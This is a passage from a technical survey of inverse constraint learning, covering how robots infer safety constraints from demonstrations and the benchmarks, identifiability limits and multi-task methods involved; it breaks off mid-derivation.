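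Anwar and colleagues plotted the rewards and violations during training but did not tabulate them. The ranking of methods is clearer in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which repeats both tests. Its own method did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method on both agents. Both methods earned far more reward and committed far fewer violations than two others. One of these, an adversarial method, adds $\log\zeta$ to the task reward, so that a forbidden step carries an enormous penalty. The other, a variational method, learns a distribution over constraints and did well in tests without transfer.

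In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues moved a constraint from HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, to a walking robot called Walker2d. The constraint was a wall 5 units in front of the start, and the network received only the robot's position. Walker2d never violated the constraint during training, partly because the network also classified a strip of safe ground in front of the wall as forbidden. This margin helps prevent violations, but it would be a problem if the new task required the robot to work close to the wall.

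These tests changed the agent's body, its task reward and, for the damaged Ant, the effects of its actions. The layout stayed the same, which is necessary for a constraint based only on position to transfer. All the robots could also stop or turn close to the boundary, which makes transfer look easier than it would be for a heavy vehicle.

### Constraints that hold on average

A hard constraint is a poor description of demonstrators who take small risks or who act in an unpredictable world. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, fix a cost limit $\epsilon$ in advance and learn a cost function whose average total stays below it. If $J^{\pi}(c)$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$, and $J^{\pi}(r)$ its expected reward, the procedure alternates between two problems:

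$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}J^{\pi}(r)\ \text{ subject to } J^{\pi}(c)\le\epsilon,$$

$$c_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}J^{\pi}(c)\ \text{ subject to } J^{\pi_E}(c)\le\epsilon .$$

The set $\Pi$ contains all policies found so far, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The second step adjusts the constraint to make the lowest-cost policy in $\Pi$ as costly as possible while keeping the cost of $\pi_E$ within the limit. A learner that earns more reward than the demonstrator by forbidden means will eventually exceed the limit.

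Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with the demonstrator's behaviour if rewards are never negative, the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the demonstrator's reward. This is a guarantee about behaviour on the original task. To show that a suitable cost always exists, the proof constructs one that is proportional to the task reward:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\frac{\epsilon\, r(s,a)}{J^{\pi_E}(r)} .$$

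Under this cost, a policy exceeds the limit if it earns more reward than the demonstrator, even if it does so safely. Such a constraint would fit the charger demonstrations without referring to the wet floor, and it would be useless for fetching a parcel. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the learned cost can be reused.

The practical algorithm replaces the minimum over $\Pi$ with a weighted average of past policies, which is easier to optimise but loses the guarantee. It gives less weight to runs that already resemble the demonstrations, because otherwise training would both raise and lower the cost of the same steps. It also uses a fixed penalty whenever the demonstrator's cost exceeds the limit, because the usual approach of adjusting the penalty's size during training tended to oscillate.

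Gaurav and colleagues compared the learned constraints with the true ones, which take the value 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over five training runs. A network that output 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25.

| Environment | Adversarial method | Hard-constraint network of 2021 | Soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
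| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole balancing, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole balancing, stay central | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The 2021 method did worst on Ant, where it found no reasonable constraint. The boundary in this test was at −1 instead of −3, which left the robot less room. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the older method may need separate tuning for each constraint, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

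On HalfCheetah, the 2021 method learned a less accurate constraint than the soft-constraint method, but its policy visited states in proportions closer to the demonstrator's. Its dissimilarity score was 7.5, against 10.2 for the soft-constraint method, although scores varied widely between training runs. Constraint accuracy matters more for transfer, because a new task will send the robot to places where the original demonstrator seldom went. Gaurav and colleagues did not test transfer, leaving out Point and the damaged Ant because those tests involve no constraint learning.

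From records of real drivers on German motorways, all three methods inferred that a car travelling at 20 metres per second should stay 60 to 80 metres behind the next one, measured between the cars' centres. Near 40 metres per second, the soft-constraint method gave 125 to 150 metres and the other two gave 160 to 180. These distances are gaps of 3 to 4.5 seconds, well above the common advice to keep 2 seconds. They may partly reflect how much space the drivers happened to have, and there is no true constraint to check them against.

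### A shared benchmark

Most early papers tested their algorithms in their own environments, which made the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests. Five involve simulated robots that must not cross a line. Two involve a car on a motorway reconstructed from 3,041 recorded traffic scenes, one with a speed limit of 40 metres per second and the other with a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars. Four more are small grid worlds.

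Liu and colleagues generated demonstrations by training a policy with the true constraint and keeping only the runs that obeyed it. They did not use the human trajectories because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow. They also had to choose constraints that the trained policy could satisfy. Many cars started above a speed limit of 30 or 35 metres per second, and the trained car often drove off the road to keep a minimum distance of 40 or 60 metres.

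The benchmark introduces the variational method mentioned above. For each state and action, a network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely different feasibility scores between 0 and 1 are. The distributions Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have an average of 0.5, but the second is much narrower and expresses far more certainty. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi\mid D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big),$$

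where $\phi$ is the feasibility score, $D$ the demonstrations, $p(\phi)$ the distribution assumed beforehand and $q$ the learned one. The first term rewards a good fit to the demonstrations, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the initial assumption. The policy then has to respect constraints sampled from $q$, which makes it more careful where the evidence is thin.

The next table gives each method's average reward without violations and the share of its runs that broke the true constraint. The classifier method trains a network to tell demonstrated steps from the learner's steps, and the maximum entropy method is the one from 2021.

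| Environment | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,025; 40% | 3,806; 0% |
| Ant | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% | 8,546; 0% | 13,670; 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
| Walker | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 127; 19% | 93; 7% |
| Swimmer | 578; 42% | 142; 84% | 64; 88% | 191; 59% |
| Motorway, speed | −19.1; 14% | −0.3; 33% | 1.0; 31% | −0.9; 24% |
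| Motorway, distance | −17.0; 19% | 3.8; 33% | 2.2; 41% | 4.6; 31% |

The variational method had the best overall record, but no method was reliable in every environment. On Swimmer, even the safest method broke the constraint in 42% of runs. On the pendulum, the reward grows as the cart moves left to −0.01, and the forbidden region begins at −0.015, so the permitted zone with the highest reward is very narrow. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, but its car frequently left the road. The other three methods' motorway rewards varied too much between runs to compare reliably.

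In Liu and colleagues' grid worlds, most of the methods learned a policy that matched the demonstrator well, but the constraints behind these policies differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. The terms that discourage over-conservative constraints had only a limited effect. Liu and colleagues did not transfer any constraint to a new environment, but these errors would be a problem for anyone who wants to.

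They also tested the methods on imperfect data. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained violations, the learners broke the constraint more often and earned less. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but it too declined sharply at 80%. But a little randomness in the environment can help. In a grid world, Gaurav and colleagues found that a 10% chance of slipping reduced the error of the learned constraint from 0.08 to 0.02, because the learner visited more states and so had more to compare with the demonstrations. With a 50% chance, the error was back at 0.08. Liu and colleagues likewise found that some noise led to stricter constraints and fewer violations, until the noise became too strong.

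### Separating the task from the constraint

All these methods take the task reward as given, so an error in it carries over into the constraint and then into any new task. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn both parts from the demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator's overall reward is a sum,

$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+r_{\text{con}}(s,a),$$

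where $r_{\text{con}}$ is a negative cost that should not depend on the task.

The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to find an overall reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that reproduce the demonstrations. Many pairs of task and constraint rewards add up to the same $r$, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It chooses the task reward whose own policy $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is as close as possible to $\pi$, as measured by

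$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

The algorithm thus attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task reward and treats only the remainder as a constraint. In practice, it learns both together and uses an approximation of this distance that takes less computation.

The user still has to choose which features the task reward may depend on, such as distance to the charger. Distance explains why the demonstrator heads for the charger but not why it makes a detour around w, so the penalty on w ends up in $r_{\text{con}}$. A preference for driving near the windows would end up there too, because distance can't explain it either. Kim and colleagues address the same problem with more data by using several tasks.

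To reuse the constraint, Jang and colleagues train a policy for a new task reward and require $-r_{\text{con}}(s,a)$ to stay within a limit at each step. They set the limit to the highest value in the demonstrations. This limit permits every demonstrated step, but a single careless step in the demonstrations would loosen it for the new task as well.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations of each. In the first, a robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. In another, the robot had to keep a set distance from a wall, and in the last, it had to press hard enough on a curved surface while wiping it. The new environments had different objects on the tray, different start and goal positions, or newly generated walls and surfaces. Their method had the lowest violation rate in all of these environments.

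The tray test covered 6,000 environments. Three of the older methods, including the 2021 network, performed similarly when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with new objects. The new method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials and beat the 2021 network, the next best, by as much as 72%. A separate test in 100 simple reaching environments indicates that the other methods did worse because they had learned part of the old task as if it were a safety rule. Their constraints correlated strongly with the true task reward, while the constraint that Jang and colleagues learned had almost no correlation with it.

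A new wall changes the layout, a kind of change the Ant tests did not cover. The method could handle it because the robot's state included its distance from the wall, so the same rule applied wherever the wall stood. New objects change the dynamics slightly, since a T-shaped object tips differently from a bar, but the permitted angle stayed the same.

Jang and colleagues also used a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with a bar on the tray, it carried a T-shaped object without large tilts, and it moved a ball along a new 3D-printed wall with a policy trained in simulation. The demonstrator was a policy that had practised for six hours with the constraint built in. The other transfer tests of this period also used trained policies as demonstrators, and every constraint was on a measurable quantity, such as a coordinate, an angle, a distance or a force. By 2023 there was good evidence,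 mostly from simulation, that a learned constraint of this simple kind can be reused. Real drivers had supplied demonstrations for a motorway constraint, but nobody had tested whether that constraint would keep a different vehicle safe.

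## What demonstrations cannot determine

Most algorithms return one constraint, but many other constraints usually fit the same demonstrations equally well. They all lead to the demonstrated behaviour on the original task but may lead to different behaviour on a new one. A constraint is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would rule out every alternative. Few constraints are identifiable without further assumptions about the demonstrator, the task reward or the form of the constraint.

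### Places that a good plan never visits

Suppose the charger robot works on a floor of five by five cells and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at one end of the middle row and the charger is at the other end, so route A is a straight line through the three cells between them. Route B runs along the next row and visits seven cells, counting the start and the charger. Any of the 18 unvisited cells could be forbidden, which gives $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible sets of forbidden cells. The demonstrations rule out only the one in eight sets that leave all three cells on A free. The remaining 229,376 sets all explain route B perfectly, and repeating the route does not rule out any more of them.

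The demonstrations don't show whether cell v is safe, because only a slower route crosses it. Routes that tie with B are harder to interpret. On this floor, the row on the other side of A offers another six-step route, and a demonstrator who never uses it may know of a danger there or may just be following a habit. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) informally treats such a tie as a violation if the two routes don't overlap, but its formal condition requires the untaken action to earn strictly more.

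These methods then keep only the constraints that forbid as little as possible. This rule leaves location v allowed by convention, although the demonstrations do not show that it is safe. If v is a stairwell, the robot will learn this only when a new task sends it there.

### The constraint that forbids everything else

The opposite choice is to forbid all 18 unvisited cells. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood favours this choice, and it also satisfies Chou and colleagues' 2018 integer program, which sets no upper limit on the number of unsafe cells. Testing the robot on the original task can't reveal that the inferred constraint is too strict, because the robot earns exactly the demonstrator's reward and never breaks the true constraint.

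An algorithm can report every explanation that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method does this when it labels a state undecided, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for rewards by estimating the whole set that fits. But a planner still has to decide eventually whether the robot may enter v.

### The size and placement of a cost

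Multiplying a soft constraint's cost and limit by the same positive number leaves the permitted policies unchanged. For example, a cost of 1 for entering w with a limit of 0.1 permits the same policies as a cost of 10 with a limit of 1. Demonstrations therefore cannot determine the scale of these numbers. This is harmless if the two stay together, but it causes errors if an engineer pairs the learned cost with a different limit or interprets its size as an amount of harm.

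Where the cost is placed matters more. Suppose that every route to the charger through w first crosses a cell x. Each of these routes has the same total cost whether the cost is 1 on w, 1 on x, or a half on each. However, the three placements give different costs for reaching a parcel on x. Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a state is harmful in itself or only leads to harm, which matters when the dynamics change.

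Yue and colleagues give a general formula for the costs that fit when the reward is known:

$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A(s,a)+V^{c}(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{c}(s')\big].$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ once and then following the demonstrator, $V^{c}(s)$ is the expected future cost from state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The weight $\zeta$ sets the size of the penalty for a higher-reward action that the demonstrator avoided, and the last two terms can move cost between successive states. For a hard constraint, $V^c$ is zero, so only whether the cost is positive matters. For a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. If the demonstrator mixes several actions, the learner knows only their average cost and needs more information to tell which actions are costly.

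### Reward changes that leave the best policy unchanged

The ambiguity grows when the task reward is also unknown, which is why, as Liu and colleagues note, most algorithms take the reward as given. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) analyses the reverse problem, where the learner knows the constraints and has to recover the reward, but its equations are also informative about inverse constraint learning.

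Even without constraints, different rewards can have the same best policy. Choose any number $\eta(s)$, called a potential, for each state, and change the reward by

$$\Delta r(s,a)=\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s')\big].$$

Potential shaping adds the potential of the current state to the agent's reward and subtracts the expected discounted potential of the next state. Over a long run, each subtraction cancels the addition at the following step, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's score changes by that same amount, so the best policy does not change.

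Demonstrations can determine the reward up to such changes if the demonstrator acts somewhat randomly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the standard model, in which the agent gets a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\tau$. (With no randomness in the environment, $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the earlier likelihood model.) If $v(s)$ is the highest expected score from state $s$, including the bonus, the best policy satisfies

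$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

A learner who knows the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ can calculate the first term. The values $v$ are unknown, but they enter the equation exactly as a potential would. Any two rewards that fit the policy therefore differ only by potential shaping, as earlier work showed.

### What an active constraint hides

This result fails once a constraint is active, meaning the demonstrator is exactly at the constraint's limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with one state and two actions, where the first action earns 0, the second earns 2, and $\tau=1$. Without a constraint, the best policy chooses the second action 88% of the time. A constraint caps this at 75%, so the demonstrator chooses it 75% of the time.

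A learner who ignores the cap would infer a reward difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, because an unconstrained agent with that difference would behave the same way. A learner who knows about the cap can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1. If it were 20 or 200, the demonstrator would still stop at 75%. Potential shaping can't produce these alternatives, because with a single state it adds the same amount to both rewards. Without the cap, a difference of 1.1 still gives 75%, the true difference gives 88%, and a difference of 20 gives almost 100%.

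In general, adding any positive multiple of an active constraint's cost to the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Similarly, when the model allows the demonstrator to avoid an action completely, the learner can lower that action's reward by any amount without contradicting the demonstrations, much as it can forbid v.

In the same equations, the cap acts as a penalty $\lambda c$ on the second action, where $c$ is the action's cost and $\lambda$ is the constraint's multiplier. If the learner knows that the reward difference is 2, it can infer that the penalty must be about 0.9 to bring the difference down to 1.1. But it can't determine $\lambda$ and $c$ separately. A cost of 1, a multiplier of 0.9 and a limit of 0.75 fit the behaviour as well as a cost of 2, a multiplier of 0.45 and a limit of 1.5. If several constraints are active, the learner can infer only the sum of their penalties.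 A constraint that isn't active has a multiplier of zero, so it doesn't affect the demonstrations.

If the reward is also unknown, the learner can determine only the reward difference minus the penalty. The 1.1 might come from a reward difference of 2 and a penalty of 0.9, a difference of 20 and a penalty of 18.9, or a difference of 1.1 and no constraint.

### When a recovered reward generalises

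Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define generalisation strictly, requiring every reward that fits the demonstrations to lead to the same best policy in all the new environments. They prove that this holds for small changes in the dynamics combined with arbitrary constraint limits if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant.

Potential shaping leaves too much ambiguity for transfer to new environments, because the shaping term depends on the dynamics. Suppose a cell u has a potential of 5, all other cells have 0, and there is no discounting. The shaped reward subtracts 5 for an action that leads into u and adds 5 for leaving. If someone polishes the floor, the robot may slide into u after an action that never used to lead there. The shaped reward subtracts nothing for that action but still adds 5 for leaving, so the robot can gain reward by repeatedly sliding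 into u and leaving.

The theorem applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions. It assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal for some reward the learner considers, that some policy stays strictly within the constraints, and that the best policy is unique and gives every action a nonzero probability. The learner also knows the dynamics, the constraints and the demonstrator's full policy. Even then, if there is more than one state and the learner considers every possible reward, the result can't generalise in this sense.

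One remedy is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner recovers the exact reward if potential shaping and the safety costs cannot produce any such sum except zero. They tested this on a 36-cell grid with rewards in two cells and limits on the time spent in two restricted areas. The learner could assign rewards either to the 20 edge cells, which satisfies the condition, or to all 36, which doesn't. The table gives the loss in true score compared with the best policy.

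| Cells that may have a reward | Learner accounts for the constraints | Loss under the original limits | Loss after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Below 10⁻⁹ | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| 36 | Yes | Below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| 20 | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 36 | No | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row almost matched the demonstrator under the original limits but lost the most when those limits were removed, because its reward also had to account for the restricted areas. These learners learned from the demonstrator's exact policy, so more demonstrations would not have helped.

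Earlier work showed that observing two demonstrators with the same reward but suitably different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant. In practice, learners have only a finite number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case without constraints and show that the guarantee can fail if the reward fits the demonstrations only approximately.

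In a two-state example, one state gives a reward of 1. One demonstrator's actions have no effect on the next state, and the other's have almost none. The exact opposite of the true reward therefore fits both demonstrators' behavior nearly perfectly. In a new environment where it can control where it goes, an agent following the opposite reward leaves the good state and performs very badly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different the demonstrators' dynamics are by an angle $\theta$ between the sets of reward changes that potential shaping allows under each. If the recovered reward makes both demonstrators optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

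$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are now constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. With a single demonstrator, they can guarantee a small loss only for similar dynamics. The constants also make the guarantee very loose in many cases, especially for long tasks and for demonstrators who act with little randomness.

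In a grid-world test, two demonstrators faced winds from different directions. The reward recovered from their demonstrations transferred better to a third wind direction, and to a robot with rearranged controls, when the winds were strong enough to make the two environments clearly different. This suggests that varying the dynamics can matter as much as collecting more demonstrations.

### What more data can settle

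More recordings of the same task reduce uncertainty about what the demonstrator does. If a soft limit lets the charger robot take A in one run out of ten, ten recordings have a 35% chance of containing only B, which would make the limit look hard. With 50 recordings, the chance is about 0.5%. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a robot that infers its partner's constraints. With two mobile robot arms, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight.

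Whether more data can settle if v is forbidden depends on how consistently the demonstrator is assumed to choose the best route. A demonstrator who always takes the best route will never use C, whether or not v is forbidden, so the recordings give no evidence about v. In the earlier Bayesian example with $\beta=1$, each run along B slightly raises the probability that v is forbidden, and 50 such runs would make the learner 99.8% sure of it. If v is safe and the real demonstrator is more consistent than the model assumes, more data will only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

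Collecting different demonstrations can help when repeating the same ones doesn't. Demonstrations of other tasks may cross v, and so may those of a less efficient demonstrator who still follows the safety rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce ambiguity about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses only imperfect demonstrators. The learner is told the most that each demonstrator can fall short of optimal, and it keeps only the rewards consistent with all these limits. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and the paper works out exactly when it shrinks the set.

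The reactions of someone nearby can also provide information about a constraint. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, the constrained robot and its partner are physically coupled, so the constraint also affects the partner's movements. With two fixed robot arms, using both robots' behaviour roughly halved the error compared with using only the constrained robot's.

A robot can also learn constraints by experimenting. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with mechanical constraints, such as whether a part slides or turns. A single recorded movement may fit either, and demonstrations by practised people can be less informative because they include fewer exploratory contacts. The robot therefore tries the actions that best distinguish the remaining possibilities. This is reasonable for learning how a drawer moves, but the most informative test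 of a safety constraint may cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent.

### What the usual assumptions provide

A known task reward lets the learner tell prohibitions from preferences only if that reward is correct. Suppose w is a noisy carpet instead of a puddle, and the demonstrator would walk up to three extra steps to avoid it. Route B adds only two steps, so the demonstrator takes it. A learner whose task reward counts only steps will forbid the carpet, and its robot will later take a 20-step detour where the demonstrator would have crossed the carpet.

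A learner that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator treats every better option the demonstrator didn't take as evidence of a constraint. If the demonstrator overlooked a safe shortcut, the learner will forbid it. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that an optimal demonstrator who leaves a better action unused must be at the cost limit. But people often stay below the limit. If the true limit allows the better action in one run out of ten and a cautious demonstrator takes it in one out of 20, the learner will infer a limit half as high, and its robot will be safe but over-conservative.

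Restricting the form of the constraint can reduce the data needed to a single observation. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, study teams of robots in which one knows about an obstacle and the others infer it from its movements. Each robot has a planned action and a safety filter, which changes the action as little as necessary. The observer knows both the plan and the filtered action. For a round obstacle with centre $\theta$ and known radius $\rho$, the filter uses the safety margin

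$$h(s)=\lVert s-\theta\rVert^2-\rho^2$$

and lets it shrink by no more than a fixed fraction per step.

Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre, its centre is 7 metres ahead, and the margin may fall by at most half in one step. The margin is $7^2-1=48$, so it must be at least 24 after the step, which means that the robot must stay 5 metres from the centre. If it planned to move 3 metres, the filter shortens the step to 2. An observer can reverse the calculation. The direction of the change shows that the obstacle is straight ahead, and the remaining distance $d$ must satisfy

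$$d^2-1=\tfrac12\big[(d+2)^2-1\big].$$

The only positive solution is $d=5$, which gives the exact position of the centre. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the answer is unique for constraints of this shape if the constraint is active and the robot can move freely enough.

The precision depends on the form the observer assumes for the constraint. If the observer thinks the radius is 2 metres, the same calculation places the centre about 46 centimetres too far away. If the robot slowed down to protect fragile cargo, the calculation can still infer an obstacle where there is none. Nguyen and colleagues check for some other explanations, such as a robot adjusting its step to stay in formation. When an obstacle and a formation constraint are active together, there is one more unknown than equations, and their method returns a solution close to the one it would have found for the obstacle alone.

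## Learning one constraint from many tasks

Repeating a task reveals little about places that the task gives no reason to enter, but a different task may give a reason to enter them. Suppose the robot now has to fetch a parcel. The shortest route takes 4 steps and crosses cell v, the next takes 6 steps, and a third takes 8 steps and crosses w. If the demonstrator walks through v, no hard constraint can forbid v. If the demonstrator takes the 6-step route instead, v becomes the most likely forbidden cell, just as w was in the charger task.

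In the earlier Bayesian example with $\beta=1$, a single detour on the parcel task raises the probability that v is forbidden from 50% to 89%. The demonstrator would have to make about 16 trips to the charger to raise it to the same level.

In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of finding a constraint shared by several tasks. Their example was a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Later researchers adapted the idea to neural networks and to demonstrators with unspecified goals.

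### One constraint player and several policy players

Kim and colleagues start from the game for a single task. The policy player solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J^{\pi}(r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\pi}(c)\le J^{\pi_E}(c),$$

where $J^{\pi}(r)$ and $J^{\pi}(c)$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ over a run of $T$ steps, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The constraint player then looks at all the policies the learner has tried so far, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_i$, and chooses a cost function from a family $\mathcal F$ by solving

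$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J^{\pi_j}(c)-J^{\pi_E}(c)\big].$$

A small extra term stops the choice from swinging too much between rounds.

With $K$ tasks, there are $K$ policy players, each with its own reward $r_k$, but still only one constraint player. The two problems become

$$\max_{\pi}\ J^{\pi}(r_k)\ \text{ subject to } J^{\pi}(c)\le 0\quad\text{for each task }k,$$

$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J^{\pi_{k,j}}(c)-J^{\pi_{E,k}}(c)\big].$$

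A cost on v may still look worthwhile from the charger task alone. But if the parcel demonstrator crosses v, that cost also raises the demonstrator's total cost, which makes the constraint player worse off.

The limit is now 0 because nobody knows what a demonstrator's cost would be on a task without demonstrations. Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1, so a limit of 0 does not create a hard constraint. They consider only cost functions that keep every demonstrator's total cost at or below 0. The algorithm also weights the cost separately for each task, since a task with a more tempting shortcut needs a stronger penalty.

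For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The reward guarantee holds because the demonstrator's policy always satisfies the limit, and the learner picks the highest-reward policy that does. The demonstrator has to be safe but doesn't have to be optimal.

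The guarantee for several tasks is about averages. Suppose that the tasks are independent draws from some distribution. With high probability, one of the learned constraints then gives policies that satisfy

$$\mathbb E\big[J^{\pi}(c^*)-J^{\pi_E}(c^*)\big]\le(\bar\varepsilon+3\varepsilon)\,T,\qquad \mathbb E\big[J^{\pi}(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r)\big]\ge-2\varepsilon T,$$

where $c^*$ is the true cost and the average is over new tasks from the same distribution. The error $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of demonstrated tasks grows. The error $\bar\varepsilon$ measures how far the constraint player's choices fell short of the best fixed choice, and it shrinks with more rounds.

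The proof assumes that the family $\mathcal F$ contains the true cost, that the demonstrators' average true cost is at most 0, that every candidate constraint allows at least one policy, and that the learner solves each planning problem exactly. Even if these assumptions hold, a robot could be safe on most deliveries and unsafe on a few. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of tasks that never appeared in the demonstrations.

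Kim and colleagues accept this because they regard recovering the exact constraint as a "red herring on realistic problems". Their condition for exact recovery requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, which would be 100 on the five-by-five floor, and each must be at the cost limit. A robot that will only ever use part of the floor does not need the constraint for the rest. Their position is reasonable for a delivery robot with a fixed routine, but less so for one whose owner often gives it new errands.

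### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on single tasks with the simulated Ant robot. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a sloping line. They gave the learner the relevant part of the state and restricted it to linear constraints. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and below 0.001 for position. An adaptation of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. These errors are weak evidence about the original method, because Kim and colleagues replaced its sampling step, which was impractical for runs of over 1,000 steps, with reinforcement learning.

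They then added random noise to the demonstrator's actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe.

The multi-task test used a maze divided into 100 cells, 36 of them walls. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. It started at the top or bottom left and had to reach one of ten goals in the rightmost column. Kim and colleagues published maps of the constraints that a neural network learned from different sets of demonstrations. Every map contains all the true walls, so the methods differ only in how many false ones they add. Counting cells in the maps gives these results:

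| Training data | False walls among 64 free cells | Goals inside a false wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Ten tasks separately, then the average | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten tasks separately, then the strictest answer | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| Ten tasks together | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The two middle rows use the same ten sets of demonstrations as the last row, but training the networks separately wastes much of that information. For example, the cell around a particular goal may appear only in the demonstrations for that goal, so nine of the ten networks are trained without evidence that it is safe. When the outputs are averaged, those nine can outweigh the one from the network trained on a visit to that cell. If a single network is trained on all the demonstrations, that visit counts as evidence for all ten tasks.

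The maps round each cell's average score to 0 or 1, which hides smaller errors, and Kim and colleagues claim only that they approximately recovered the maze. The learner matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after one round of constraint learning, without practising in the true maze. However, it was tested on the same ten goals it had demonstrations for. A map without false walls should help it reach a new goal, but the experiment did not test this. The demonstrators were again trained policies, and the learner knew the reward for every task.

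### Mixtures of safe policies

Knowing every reward is a strong requirement when the demonstrators are human. Two drivers may take different roads because they have different destinations or because one likes the view. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require knowing what each demonstrator wanted. It needs only safe demonstrations and a list of features from which the costs can be calculated.

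The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that it accumulates on average,

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j(s,a)=\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(s,a)$, with an unknown limit $\xi_j$. A policy's expected cost is then $\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)$, where $\mathbf f(\pi)$ is the policy's expected feature vector. With two features, this vector is a point on a plane.

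Take $k$ demonstrated policies that respect every limit, and a new policy $\pi$ whose point is a weighted average of theirs, so that $\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. For each cost,

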